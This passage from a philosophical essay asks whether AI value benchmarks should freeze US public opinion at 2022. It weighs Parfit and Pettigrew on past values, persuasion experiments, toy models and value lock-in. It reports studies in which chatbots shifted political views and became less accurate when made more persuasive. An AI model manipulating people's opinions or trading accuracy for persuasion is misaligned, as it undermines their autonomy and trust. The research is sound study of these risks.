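But Parfit adds that a person who accepts this about themselves still believes what they used to believe, even if they care about it less. Similarly, an American who concludes that a chatbot talked her into wanting less immigration will presumably return to her earlier answer, and the next Gallup poll will record it. A current poll therefore already reflects every correction that people are ready to make. With respect to corrupted values, the frozen benchmark differs from the current poll only where people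 have changed their minds and stand by the change. In those cases, the benchmark's defender has to overrule them on the ground that they cannot see that their values have been corrupted.

Pettigrew discusses a problem with using people's approval to judge nudges, which steer choices without forbidding anything. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the people nudged approve of it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that a nudge can change people's values, and that they may then approve of it only because it has done so. Similarly, a public's contentment with its present opinions does not show that AI had no improper part in forming them. The difficulty applies to 2022 as well as 2026. The public was presumably content with its opinions then too, and television, schools and recommendation algorithms had all helped form them.

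A defender might say instead that AI has changed people's answers but not their values. Pettigrew has a pair of cases that fit this idea. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is proud of facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Many people feel that he should not send for one, which seems to show that his past values count. But Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values have not changed. Fear is stopping him from acting on them, much as a craving can stop someone who still cares about their health. Brenda, another atheist, converts after being overwhelmed by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a visit to the Vatican. When she is dying after a car accident on the way home, nobody thinks she is wrong to call a priest.

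If the public is like Bill, a poll from 2022 may be a better guide to what people value today than a poll taken now. But the old poll would then matter only as evidence of *today's* values. A better survey, which gave people time to reflect and no access to a chatbot, would serve the same purpose. The old poll would also grow less useful as more people became like Brenda.

### Judging by idealised values

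The result could also be judged by what people would value if they knew more, reasoned carefully and were free from manipulation. This standard is not tied to any year, so in principle it could rank 2022 above both 1950 and 2026 without favouritism. But nobody can poll people in that state, so there is no way to tell whether their answer to the immigration question would be nearer to 38 per cent or 29.

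Idealising the judge makes it less dependent on the values of a particular time but does not remove the dependence, because somebody still has to decide what counts as knowing more and reasoning well, and will use their own values to do it. Parfit makes this point about a person who tries to act on values that hold at all times, and who can do no better than act on the ones he now believes to be valid. An educated American of 1950 would have had firm ideas about what a sound mind and a free discussion were, and those ideas would have differed from ours.

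Idealised values give the defender some help. Almost everyone, in any year, would agree that manipulation is a bad way to acquire an opinion. If AI influence is mostly manipulation, an idealised judge will be suspicious of opinions formed under it. That is a reason to doubt particular changes in opinion since 2022, but not to reject them all. Some people will have changed their minds because immigration itself changed.

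A humbler view is that no public, including today's, should trust its own judgment very far. Parfit considers the same doubt in an individual, who may ask why he should assume that he is more likely to be right now than at other times. He replies that this doubt extends to other people. If my present self has no special authority, then I should give equal weight to everybody who is as likely to be right as I am. For a public, this would mean consulting the publics of 1950 and 2012 and the people of other countries along with the public of 2022. Parfit was torn about the argument, since it also seems absurd to say that I must not value more what I do value more, but the public of 2022 gets no special standing whether one accepts the argument or rejects it.

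### Weighing past, present and future values

Pettigrew's own answer is to share the authority out. He treats a person as a group whose members are the selves that the person has been, is and will be. Each self has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much that self values it. When the person chooses, the value of an act is

Σₛ P(s) · Σᵢ αᵢ · Uᵢ(s),

where P(s) is the probability that the act leads to outcome s, Uᵢ(s) is how much self i values that outcome, and αᵢ is the weight given to self i. Pettigrew lets the weights differ between outcomes, which the formula here leaves out.

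For public opinion, we can replace each self with the public of a given year. Freezing then gives 2022 a weight of 1 and every other year 0, while tracking gives the current year 1 and every other year 0. Slow updating falls between the two. If a developer moves the record halfway towards current opinion each year, the weights in 2026 are a half for 2026, a quarter for 2025, an eighth for 2024 and a sixteenth each for 2023 and 2022. These weights produce the 33.8 per cent calculated above. The disagreement is then about which weights to use, and the defender has to explain why one year should get all the weight.

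Pettigrew rejects the view, which he finds in the philosopher Richard Brandt, that past values should always count for nothing. His example is Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise, but has now lost interest in music and wants to study physics. He compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother made sacrifices for her education and wanted her to go to university. Pettigrew thinks it would be reasonable for Roshni to give her grandmother's wish some weight, and equally reasonable for Blandine to give some weight to the wishes of the earlier selves whose work has benefited her. He goes further and defends what he calls the Beneficiary Principle, according to which people who have justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice *ought* to give some weight to the preferences of those who made it.

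This is the most promising argument for listening to a past public, but it does not single out the public of 2022. It applies to whoever made the sacrifices, and the generation that fought the Second World War has at least as good a claim as the adults of 2022. It also supports giving past preferences some weight, whereas a freeze gives them all the weight.

Parfit is more doubtful about past desires. From the age of 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would go on wanting it. He later lost the desire without ever deciding that poetry mattered less. He says most of us would find it hard to believe that he now has a strong reason to write poems. He also distinguishes this kind of desire from those conditional on their own persistence, such as a wish to swim tonight if one still feels like it. Survey answers are surely closer to the wish to swim. When people told Gallup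 in July 2022 that they wanted less immigration, they were talking about the policy of the day. Few can have meant that machines should keep repeating that view after they had changed their minds.

Tomašev and colleagues cite Pettigrew's book as part of an established case against freezing preferences. This is a little too strong, because Pettigrew finds hardly any rational limits on how people may weight their past and other selves, and on his view a person who put all the weight on one past self might not be irrational. But he offers considerations for choosing weights, and they count against a freeze. One is how closely the present self is connected to the other selves through shared memories, beliefs and values. Most of the adults whom Gallup sampled in 2022 are still alive, so today's public is more closely connected to the public of 2022 than to that of 1950, and more closely still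 to that of 2025. Weights based on connection fade gradually with time, with no sudden change at 2022. Pettigrew also denies that people must weight all their selves equally, since this could alienate them from their own decisions. A freeze would alienate the whole public in this way, because its present views would count for nothing in how AI systems handle contested questions.

The values of future publics would also get no weight. Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's case of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If he treats both sets of values as preferences, it is prudent for him to keep open the option of a respectable life. If he is convinced that his future values are worthless, he may refuse to give them any weight now. Unlike him, people who freeze the benchmark at 2022 refuse to give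 weight to later values without knowing what those values will be.

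## Whether 2022 is the last date free of AI influence

The only part of the case for freezing public values that includes a date is the claim that 2022 was the last year in which the public formed its opinions without chatbots.

1. AI has shaped public opinion since the end of 2022.
2. Opinion that AI has shaped has less authority as a standard for judging AI.
3. Among the dates before AI shaped opinion, the latest is the best.
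4. The latest such date is 2022.
5. The benchmark should therefore be public opinion in 2022.

The 2022 date is the easiest part of the proposal to accept, though anyone worried about older influences such as recommendation algorithms has a reason to choose an earlier one.

### Legitimacy rather than goodness

The argument for 2022 concerns the legitimacy of opinions, meaning whether people formed them in a way that entitles them to count, rather than whether they are right or would have good results. Detectives rely on the same distinction when they prefer the statement a witness gave before she spoke to the suspect's lawyer. They don't think she was wiser then, but her later account may contain something the lawyer put there, and they can't tell which parts. A defender of 2022 can likewise admit that the public of that year was badly wrong about immigration. The defender can also accept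 that each year looks best by its own values, because the defender ranks opinions by where they came from.

The reversal test covers only consequences, so it is less clear that it applies to the view that nobody may judge a company's product by opinions the product helped to form, even if the influence did no harm. Asking whether the opposite would be good does not answer a defender of this view, because the view does not depend on the influence having bad results.

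Most people would say independence from AI influence matters because AI systems could otherwise lead public opinion somewhere bad and still score well on the benchmark. They would want the latest date free of that influence because a recent snapshot serves people better than an old one. Both reasons are about consequences, so the reversal test still applies. A defender of the 2022 date can answer it by pointing out that older snapshots are more out of date and newer ones contain AI influence.

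Unlike the measure in the equality case, this explanation does not make 2022 best by definition. If it is true, the defender passes.

### How far a conversation with AI moves people

Experiments leave little doubt that AI systems can change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 percentage points towards the model's side in the average condition. Those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. A month after talking to one of the models, GPT-4o, participants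 still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's views 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the AI systems moved people's views a further 4.6 points. When the researchers restricted the AI to messages of human length at human writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more claims than a person has time to type.

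For the freeze, the most important result is how much of the effect lasts. In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants gave new ratings, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This follow-up deserves a little less trust than the main experiments, because the researchers had not registered a plan for it in advance and about a third of the participants did not return. It still suggests that one conversation with an AI has a small effect that lasts for months.

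American voters moved less. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes.

In all these experiments, somebody had set the chatbot up to persuade, which is not how most people use one. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) is more relevant to everyday use. It reports that people's social and political opinions shifted after they read a chatbot's summaries of historical events, even though nobody had designed the summaries to change minds. Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), which appears to cover the same research, describes the shifts as subtle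 and notes that they can occur even when the answers are accurate and the questions neutral. If that holds up, AI can influence people's opinions without anyone intending it.

### From experiments to public opinion

No population survey seems to have traced a shift in public opinion to AI. This is weak evidence that AI has caused no shift, because a real one could be too small for a poll to detect or too hard to separate from the effects of other events since 2022.

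The effect may be small because people seldom argue about politics with chatbots. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. Only 3.9 per cent had political content. In those, users mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and only a small minority stated an opinion. The collections are not a sample of the public, since they come from people who agreed to release their conversations, chose to share them or used a site for comparing models. But if they are any guide, people rarely spend a quarter of an hour debating a policy with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also doubted that many people would keep up such demanding conversations outside a paid survey. The Yale finding is a reason to expect a larger effect, because it concerns requests for information,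 which Zu found to be common.

By a rough calculation, if every adult in a country had one conversation as persuasive as those in the 2026 experiments, and every chatbot argued for the same side, average agreement would be about 2 points higher on a 100-point scale several months later. If only one adult in ten had such a conversation, the rise would be 0.2 points, and if chatbots argued for different sides, much of the effect would cancel out. A change of 2 points would be hard to detect with an ordinary poll, and a change of 0.2 points would be impossible to detect.

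This calculation may also be too low. People talk to chatbots many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. AI can also influence people who have never used a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI systems write a growing share of social media posts and that political campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

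The defender needs AI influence to be large only relative to the other changes in opinion since 2022, not in absolute terms. Suppose that a poll figure has changed by D points since then, and that AI caused A of those points. Without AI, the figure would have changed by D − A. Today's figure therefore differs from the no-AI figure by A, and the frozen 2022 figure differs from it by D − A. So the frozen figure is closer to the no-AI figure only if AI caused more than half of the change.

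Gallup's immigration question shows how demanding this condition is. The share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2026, from 38 per cent to 29. If AI caused 2 of those points, the figure without AI would be 31, which is 2 points from today's figure and 7 from the frozen 2022 one. AI would have to account for at least 5 of the 9 points for the frozen figure to be closer. Nobody knows how much of the fall AI caused, but Gallup's pollsters had other explanations for it, and the share had risen by 17 points between 2022 and 2024. A steady push from chatbots in one direction cannot explain both movements. The defender's case would be stronger on a question that people often put to chatbots, where the chatbots all lean the same way and little else has changed.

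### Different answers from the same people

Even without any influence, people sometimes answer the same question differently later. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens with moral questions. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient with eight facts, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. People judged 60 pairs at each sitting, and the sittings were about two days apart. Six pairs appeared twice at every sitting, with the order of the facts and the patients shuffled so that nobody would recognise the repeats.

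The 404 people who gave valid answers at three or more sittings changed their answer to the same pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. Answers were least stable where the facts favoured different answers, and among people who took more of the facts into account.

These people changed their answers within days without any chatbot trying to persuade them. So if a person answers a moral question differently in 2026 than in 2022, that alone does not show AI influence. This is less of a problem for public polls than for records of individuals, because random switches from yes to no are mostly offset by random switches from no to yes. Such noise cannot explain a 17-point swing, but it would badly mislead anyone who blamed AI for every difference between one person's answers before and after chatbots.

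Keswani and colleagues also tried to work out why people had changed. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices at each sitting to see which facts the person seemed to rely on. Models from sittings further apart agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and time. Some people relied on fewer facts in later sittings. They might have worked out what they cared about, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers, or they might have been tired, in which case it should ignore those answers. The researchers could not tell which from the choices alone, and concluded that they would also need people's reasons.

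The same difficulty affects the comparison between 2022 and 2026, where the pollsters have far less information about each person. The kidney study is a limited guide to that comparison because its sittings covered days, not years, its patients were imaginary, and its participants were not doctors. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods, but a study of this length cannot show how many of those changes would be improvements.

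### Whether AI influence takes away authority

Proof that AI influenced an opinion would not by itself show that the opinion has less authority. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately teach children fairness and tolerance, and that public health bodies consider it legitimate to change a smoker's wish to smoke. Most people accept these influences. If a voter changes her mind because she learned from a chatbot what a tax costs, her new opinion seems to deserve more weight than her old one.

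Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims that the models made in 2025 and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, the most persuasive strategy, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the 2026 experiments, participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Someone who changed her mind after such a conversation may have learned something or come to believe something false, and she would have trouble telling which.

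People use some judgment about where an argument comes from. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT persuaded them less if they had first read a warning that its training data favoured the other political party. However, simply telling readers that an AI had written a message made no significant difference to its effect in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, where AI-written messages moved readers' views of policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People seem to be wary of an AI they think favours the other side, but not of AI in general, and someone who asks a chatbot for a neutral summary of a historical event has no reason to be wary.

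The defender could object that AI influence creates a conflict of interest. A judge should not hear her brother's case even if she would decide it fairly, and a chatbot's maker should not benefit from a standard that the chatbot helped to set, even if everything the chatbot told people was true. This objection is better than saying that AI influence is often inaccurate and gets past people's defences, which would count against only some of it. It keeps the argument about legitimacy, and it is a good but limited reply.

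A conflict of interest doesn't establish how much authority an opinion loses when AI has shaped it. It is usually a reason for caution in proportion to its likely effect. If chatbots have moved the public half a point on some question, the conflict is real, but the current poll is still a good record of what people think. AI-shaped opinion can therefore lose some authority and still keep nearly all of it. A defender of the 2022 date needs that loss to be greater than whatever authority a four-year-old poll has lost since it was taken.

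### Recency runs out

The defender prefers the latest date before chatbots. This must be because snapshots of public values get worse with age, since otherwise 2012 or 1965 would do as well. But by 2032, a 2022 snapshot will be as out of date as a 2012 snapshot was in 2022.

A fixed snapshot of public values is most recent on the day the pollsters finish, and it becomes less so every year. The defender can correctly reply that 2022 will always be ten years more recent than 2012. On recency, that makes 2022 always preferable to 2012, but not always preferable to 2027 or 2031, because the advantage of those later dates over 2022 grows as 2022 recedes.

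The witness's statement describes a burglary that is over, so if it was accurate in 2022, it will still be accurate in 2040. But a poll about immigration describes what people want done about a changing situation, so it can become inaccurate even if nobody interferes with it.

The 2022 snapshot also loses legitimacy over time. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's early lives shape their core values and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. A poll of adults in July 2022 left out everyone born after July 2004, so by 2040 no adult under 36 will have had any say in the benchmark. This should matter to a defender who cares about where opinions come from, because the snapshot represents the public's opinion only insofar as the public supplied it.

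### A toy model of the best date

Staleness and AI influence pull in opposite directions, and an invented example shows how the best date depends on the way each of them grows. The numbers are illustrations and estimate nothing. Suppose that in year T, using a snapshot from year t costs

(T − t)² + 10 × (the number of years by which t is later than 2022).

The squared term is the penalty for staleness, and the other is the penalty for AI influence. In 2026 a snapshot from 2022 has a total penalty of 16. One from 2021 has 25, one from 2023 has 9 + 10 = 19, and one from 2026 has 40, so 2022 is best. It is still best in 2027, with 25 against 26 for 2023. The 2023 snapshot becomes the best in 2028, with 35 against 36 for 2022. From then on the best snapshot is five years old, so it dates from 2025 in 2030 and from 2035 in 2040.

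This is because moving the snapshot forward by a year always adds 10 to the penalty for AI influence, while the reduction in the staleness penalty depends on the snapshot's age. Going from five years old to four reduces it by 9, and going from six to five reduces it by 11. The gap between a 2022 snapshot and the best one therefore grows over time. In 2032 the 2022 snapshot has a total penalty of 100, against 75 for the best snapshot, and in 2042 it has 400, against 175. For someone who thinks AI influence is twice as bad and replaces the 10 with 20, 2022 is the best date only until 2032, and afterwards the best date trails the present by ten years.

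Now suppose that the harm from staleness grows by 1 for each year of the snapshot's age. Moving the snapshot forward by a year removes 1 unit of that harm but adds 10 from AI influence, however old the snapshot is, so 2022 always remains the best date. If the harm from staleness grew by 11 a year instead, the current poll would be best from the start. When both harms grow at constant rates, the best date is either always 2022 or always the present.

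The two rules for staleness correspond to two ways in which opinion might change. Suppose that what people want moves by one point a year, and that the penalty for a stale snapshot is the square of its error. If opinion always moves in the same direction, a snapshot is 16 points out after sixteen years and the penalty is 256, as the squared rule predicts. If a coin toss decides the direction each year, the movements partly cancel. The average squared error of such a random walk equals the number of steps, so after sixteen years the snapshot is typically about 4 points out and the average penalty is 16, as the straight-line rule predicts. A freeze therefore does much better when opinion moves back and forth at random than when it keeps moving in one direction.

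AI influence may not grow in a straight line either. In the 2026 experiments, about 14 per cent of the effect remained after several months. Suppose that AI adds 10 units of influence each year and that 14 per cent of the total survives into the next year. Accumulated influence is 10 in the first year, 11.4 in the second and about 11.6 from the third year on, so a snapshot from 2040 is hardly more affected than one from 2025. Influence may also have started slowly. ChatGPT had no users before November 2022, so it can have had little effect on a poll taken in early 2023. By July 2025 it had about 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's count, as reported by Zu. The last row of the table represents a slow start with values of 1 for 2023, 4 for 2024, 9 for 2025 and so on.

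| Cost of staleness | Cost of AI influence | Best snapshot in 2026 | Best in 2030 | Best in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the age | 10 for each year after 2022 | 2022 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 1 a year | 10 for each year after 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Square of the age | Fades, levelling off near 11.6 | 2026 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 1 a year | Fades, levelling off near 11.6 | 2022 | 2022 | 2040 |
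| Square of the age | Starts slowly, then speeds up | 2024 | 2026 | 2031 |

Only one of the five rows supports a permanent freeze. The slow start is the most awkward case for the defender. If chatbots had almost no effect in their first months, a poll from mid-2023 is more current than one from 2022 and practically as free of AI influence. For 2022 to be a local optimum, AI influence has to arrive so abruptly that the harm from choosing a slightly later date outweighs the gain in freshness.

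### Evidence that would decide between the shapes

The easier question is how a snapshot of public opinion loses accuracy as it ages. Pollsters have asked some questions in the same words for decades, so anyone can compare the answers one, five, ten and twenty years apart. If the comparison uses only polls from before ChatGPT, chatbots cannot have affected the result. Opinion on Gallup's immigration question seems to wander rather than drift in one direction, since a ten-year-old snapshot was closer to current opinion in 2022 than a two-year-old one was in 2024. This helps the defender on immigration. Where opinion changes because younger generations replace older ones, as Inglehart's account suggests it often does, it should drift, and an old snapshot should lose accuracy at an increasing rate. The pattern may well differ from one question to the next, in which case no single date is best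 for the whole benchmark.

The growth of AI influence is harder to measure. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that researchers should stop concentrating on single conversations and track how people change over months and years of using chatbots. The controlled trials they list lasted three to twelve weeks. Such trials can isolate a cause, but participants drop out, and those who stay may behave differently because they know their conversations are being recorded. The people willing to join may also be unusual. Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems, but they cannot show what the same people would have thought without a chatbot.

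Researchers can sometimes use a sudden event in place of a controlled trial. Zu compared American conversations with chatbots just before and just after the Associated Press declared the winner of the 2024 presidential election, with conversations from other countries as a control. After the announcement, Americans' political messages contained more opinions, and more extreme ones, while messages from elsewhere did not change in this way. Researchers could use the same design to measure how chatbots affect people's opinions, by polling people before and after a widely used chatbot changes how it answers a question. A shift among its users that fades within months would favour the rows of the table in which influence levels off, and one that lasts and grows would favour the defender.

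No experiment can settle how bad a point of AI influence is compared with a point of staleness. Someone who only wants to know what the public would think without AI should count them equally, and then the frozen figure is better only where AI has caused more than half of the change. A defender who cares about conflicts of interest will count AI influence more heavily, perhaps two or five times as heavily, which makes the freeze last longer. The defender could also hold that any AI influence disqualifies a snapshot, however stale the alternative is. That position is consistent, and it makes 2022 the right date in every future year, whatever the polls and trials find. In 2100, AI systems would then be guided by the opinions of a public whose youngest members were about 96 years old.

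## Other reasons for keeping the values of 2022

Someone who doubts that 2022 was the last date free of AI influence may have other reasons for keeping that year's opinions. Bostrom and Ord allowed four kinds of reply to the reversal test, based on adaptation, transition costs, risk and person-affecting ethics. Each has a counterpart for public values. None depends on how much chatbots have influenced anybody, which may help a defender of 2022 but also makes it harder to use these replies to justify choosing a particular year.

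### Long-tested values

Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and critic of the French Revolution, thought that each person's reason was limited and that old customs held the experience of many generations. The adaptation argument for values is strongest in this form, because a society can learn something useful that none of its members can explain. For centuries, cooks in Mexico soaked their maize in limewater. When Europeans adopted maize without soaking it, many developed pellagra, a vitamin deficiency that the soaking prevents. A clever reformer could easily have dismissed the soaking as superstition, and moral customs may have similar hidden benefits.

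*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), a short essay arguing against Bostrom and Ord, goes further and defends the preference for the status quo itself. It suggests that our innate inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value, whether or not we can give reasons for them. On this view, unease about what AI is doing to public opinion is some evidence that something valuable is at risk.

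But Burke's argument favours values that have lasted, and much of what a 2022 poll records had not, such as Gallup's figure of 38 per cent for less immigration. A careful follower of Burke might keep only the answers that had stayed within a few points for fifty years. Today's polls will probably match those of 2022 on most of these, so freezing them would change very little. The argument has force only where an answer that had been stable for decades has moved sharply since 2022, which would be a good reason to look into the cause before updating the benchmark.

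Bostrom and Ord describe four limits on the adaptation argument, which weaken it further. The most important is that the environment may have changed. They point out that people living on the savanna had little use for literacy, numeracy or long concentration on abstract material. Similarly, it used to be sensible to trust someone who gave a long, detailed answer to a difficult question, because usually only a person who had studied the subject could give one. Chatbots now give such answers about anything. Inherited wisdom is therefore a poor guide to dealing with chatbots, though it may still be sound on how to treat strangers.

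Trade-offs change too. A larger brain used scarce energy and made birth more dangerous, but plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced both problems. Strict rules about sex outside marriage likewise made more sense before reliable contraception. Evolution can also miss a useful combination of mutations if having only some of them is harmful. Harmful customs can persist for a similar reason. Where gentlemen fought duels, a man who refused alone lost his reputation, even if all of them would have been better off without duelling.

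Finally, what survives need not be good for people. Bostrom and Ord note that cruelty and plunder may well have helped our ancestors reproduce. Slavery lasted for thousands of years because it suited people who had the power to keep it going.

A defender could correctly answer that these limits count against old customs in general, not especially those of 2022. But freezing values creates a further difficulty. Natural selection keeps hearts in proportion by continuing to weed out the bad ones, and customs likewise keep reflecting experience only while people are free to drop those that fail. Burke held that a state without the means of change had no means of preserving itself. His argument supports updating the benchmark slowly, but it is hard to see how it could support freezing it.

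### The cost of changing a standard

Changing a values benchmark, like switching to the metric system, is disruptive. Developers have to repeat some of their training and testing, and users have to relearn what to expect. Bostrom and Ord answered a similar objection to increasing intelligence by arguing that society would go through the transition once and benefit permanently. They added that schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons. Their reply is weaker for a values benchmark, because a developer who tracks public opinion has to go through the transition repeatedly.

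A fixed standard is also harder to manipulate, because every update gives companies, campaigners and governments a chance to influence the questions or the sample. Countries make their constitutions hard to amend partly for this reason. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a party that wins one election cannot rewrite the rules for the next. A fixed benchmark would stop an AI company from improving its score by shifting public opinion.

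Recurring costs justify infrequent updates, though, and a permanent freeze is a different matter. Suppose that each update costs 30 units, and that a snapshot which is *a* years old does *a*² units of harm that year. A developer who updates every *n* years then pays, on average,

30/n + (n − 1)(2n − 1)/6

units a year. This comes to 30 for yearly updates, 11 for updates every four years and 31.5 for updates every ten years. Four years is the best interval. If each update cost ten times as much, the best interval would only double, to eight years. The numbers are invented and leave AI influence aside, but as long as the harm from staleness keeps growing, no finite cost makes it best never to update.

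The cost of changing also gives no support to 2022 in particular. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) imagines a genie who offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right without the usual costs. The genie will reverse the road signs, and drivers will wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left. Suppose, similarly, that AI developers had adopted the 2022 benchmark, and the genie offered to replace it with one from 2019, with every test already adjusted. Anyone whose only reason for keeping 2022 was the cost of changing should not mind. But nobody seems to have adopted the 2022 benchmark, so for now the cost of changing counts against it.

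A fixed standard may also be less predictable than it looks, because people keep asking new questions. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how advanced AI could preserve values, observes that writing records only a small part of what anyone thinks. Nobody can now work out what the author of the Bible would have thought about moral dilemmas created by later technology. A poll records even less. Few polls from 2022 will have asked whether a company may sell a chatbot that imitates a customer's dead mother. Somebody would have to extend the old answers to the new question, as judges do with an old constitution, and would gain some of the power that the freeze was meant to keep anyone from having.

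### Irreversible drift and irreversible freezes

Bostrom and Ord illustrate the argument from risk with a society that does not know which of two curves describes its situation. A small change would bring an improvement on one curve and a disaster on the other, so the society may sensibly stay where it is. But they point out that uncertainty favours staying put only if the expected losses from change are larger than the expected gains.

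Defenders of 2022 values can argue that AI might change what people want in a way they would never reverse, because they would no longer wish to. A small chance of such a change could outweigh the likely benefit of tracking public opinion, which would make a 2022 benchmark a kind of insurance. For example, if tracking public opinion has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 units and a 10 per cent chance of losing 200, it loses 11 units on average.

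But a freeze could be irreversible. *AGI and Lock-in* considers what would be possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. An institution could store copies of a detailed description of its values in many places and use digital error correction to stop them from degrading. If it faced a difficult decision, or suspected that its AI systems had drifted, it could restart a copy in its original state and ask for a ruling. The paper concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers supported such an institution, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. The paper claims only that this is feasible, and it acknowledges that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they could not later change.

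A values benchmark for chatbots is far more limited. Developers could drop it next year, and it would not stop anyone from voting. The comparison matters mainly if AI systems come to make many of society's decisions, because a frozen benchmark would then affect much more than conversation.

Another of Bostrom and Ord's replies to the argument from risk is that raising intelligence would also reduce some risks, because cleverer people would deal better with pandemics and other threats. The ability to change one's mind gives similar protection. Suppose people discover in 2030 that some common use of AI harms children, and revise their opinions. A frozen benchmark would then favour AI systems that still reflected the old opinions.

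A freeze could also prevent gains that nobody can foresee. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, humour or music, and the public of 2022 is also badly placed to judge what it would gain from future moral changes. Those gains may not be larger than the losses, but a calculation that counts only corrupted values will favour the freeze even if they are.

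### A freeze with an end date

Many of these dangers are smaller if the freeze is temporary. Suppose there is a one in five chance that AI influence is corrupting public values, and that five years of research will show whether it is. Tracking public values as they change does no harm if the influence is harmless and 100 units of harm if it is corrupting, because the damage is permanent. A permanent freeze does 50 units of harm either way, because the frozen values become outdated. A five-year freeze does 5 units of harm if the influence turns out to be harmless and the developers then update the values. If the influence turns out to be corrupting, the developers extend the freeze, which then does the full 50 units of harm.

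| Policy | Cost if AI influence is harmless | Cost if it is corrupting | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Permanent freeze | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Five-year freeze, then a decision | 5 | 50 | 14 |

With these invented numbers, the temporary freeze does better than the permanent one unless corruption is certain, and better than tracking if the chance of corruption is above about 9 per cent. The advantage comes from waiting for information, so it disappears if nobody does the research or if the research cannot separate AI influence from other causes.

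It also matters whether the freeze ends. If there is a chance *q* that developers will keep it for good even though the influence is harmless, the average loss rises to 14 + 36*q*, and tracking becomes the better policy once *q* is above one in six. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to worry about this. Much of the cost of making a society stable may be fixed, such as the cost of setting up central enforcement and ways of vetting important AI systems. Once people have paid it, they may be able to make the arrangement last far longer for little extra money. The risk also grows with each extension. If each review had a 5 per cent chance of making the freeze permanent, the chance after ten reviews would be about 40 per cent. An expiry date would help, because the freeze would then lapse unless people acted to renew it.

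The study also describes good uses people might have for stability, such as protecting basic human rights for a very long time or stopping anyone else from locking in bad values. It suggests an institution that resists every change except those from a source people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A values benchmark could work in a similar way. Its figures would stay the same when polls moved and change only if people voted to amend them. A company could then influence the benchmark only by winning an open vote. Chatbots could still persuade voters, so this would not remove AI influence, but opponents would have a chance to object before a change took effect.

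In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes something similar for whole societies: a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He admits the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to protect the long reflection could itself impose one set of values. He also doubts that deliberation by experts has done much to change values in the past.

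Hanson's objection also applies, to a lesser degree, to a temporary freeze, because whoever can keep the benchmark fixed for five years can probably keep it fixed for fifty. But Hanson is also sceptical about permanence. He notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change their values greatly, and that software decays even though it never dies. If he is right, irreversible drift and an irreversible freeze are both less likely than people fear, and the case for guarding against either is weaker.

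### The people a benchmark serves

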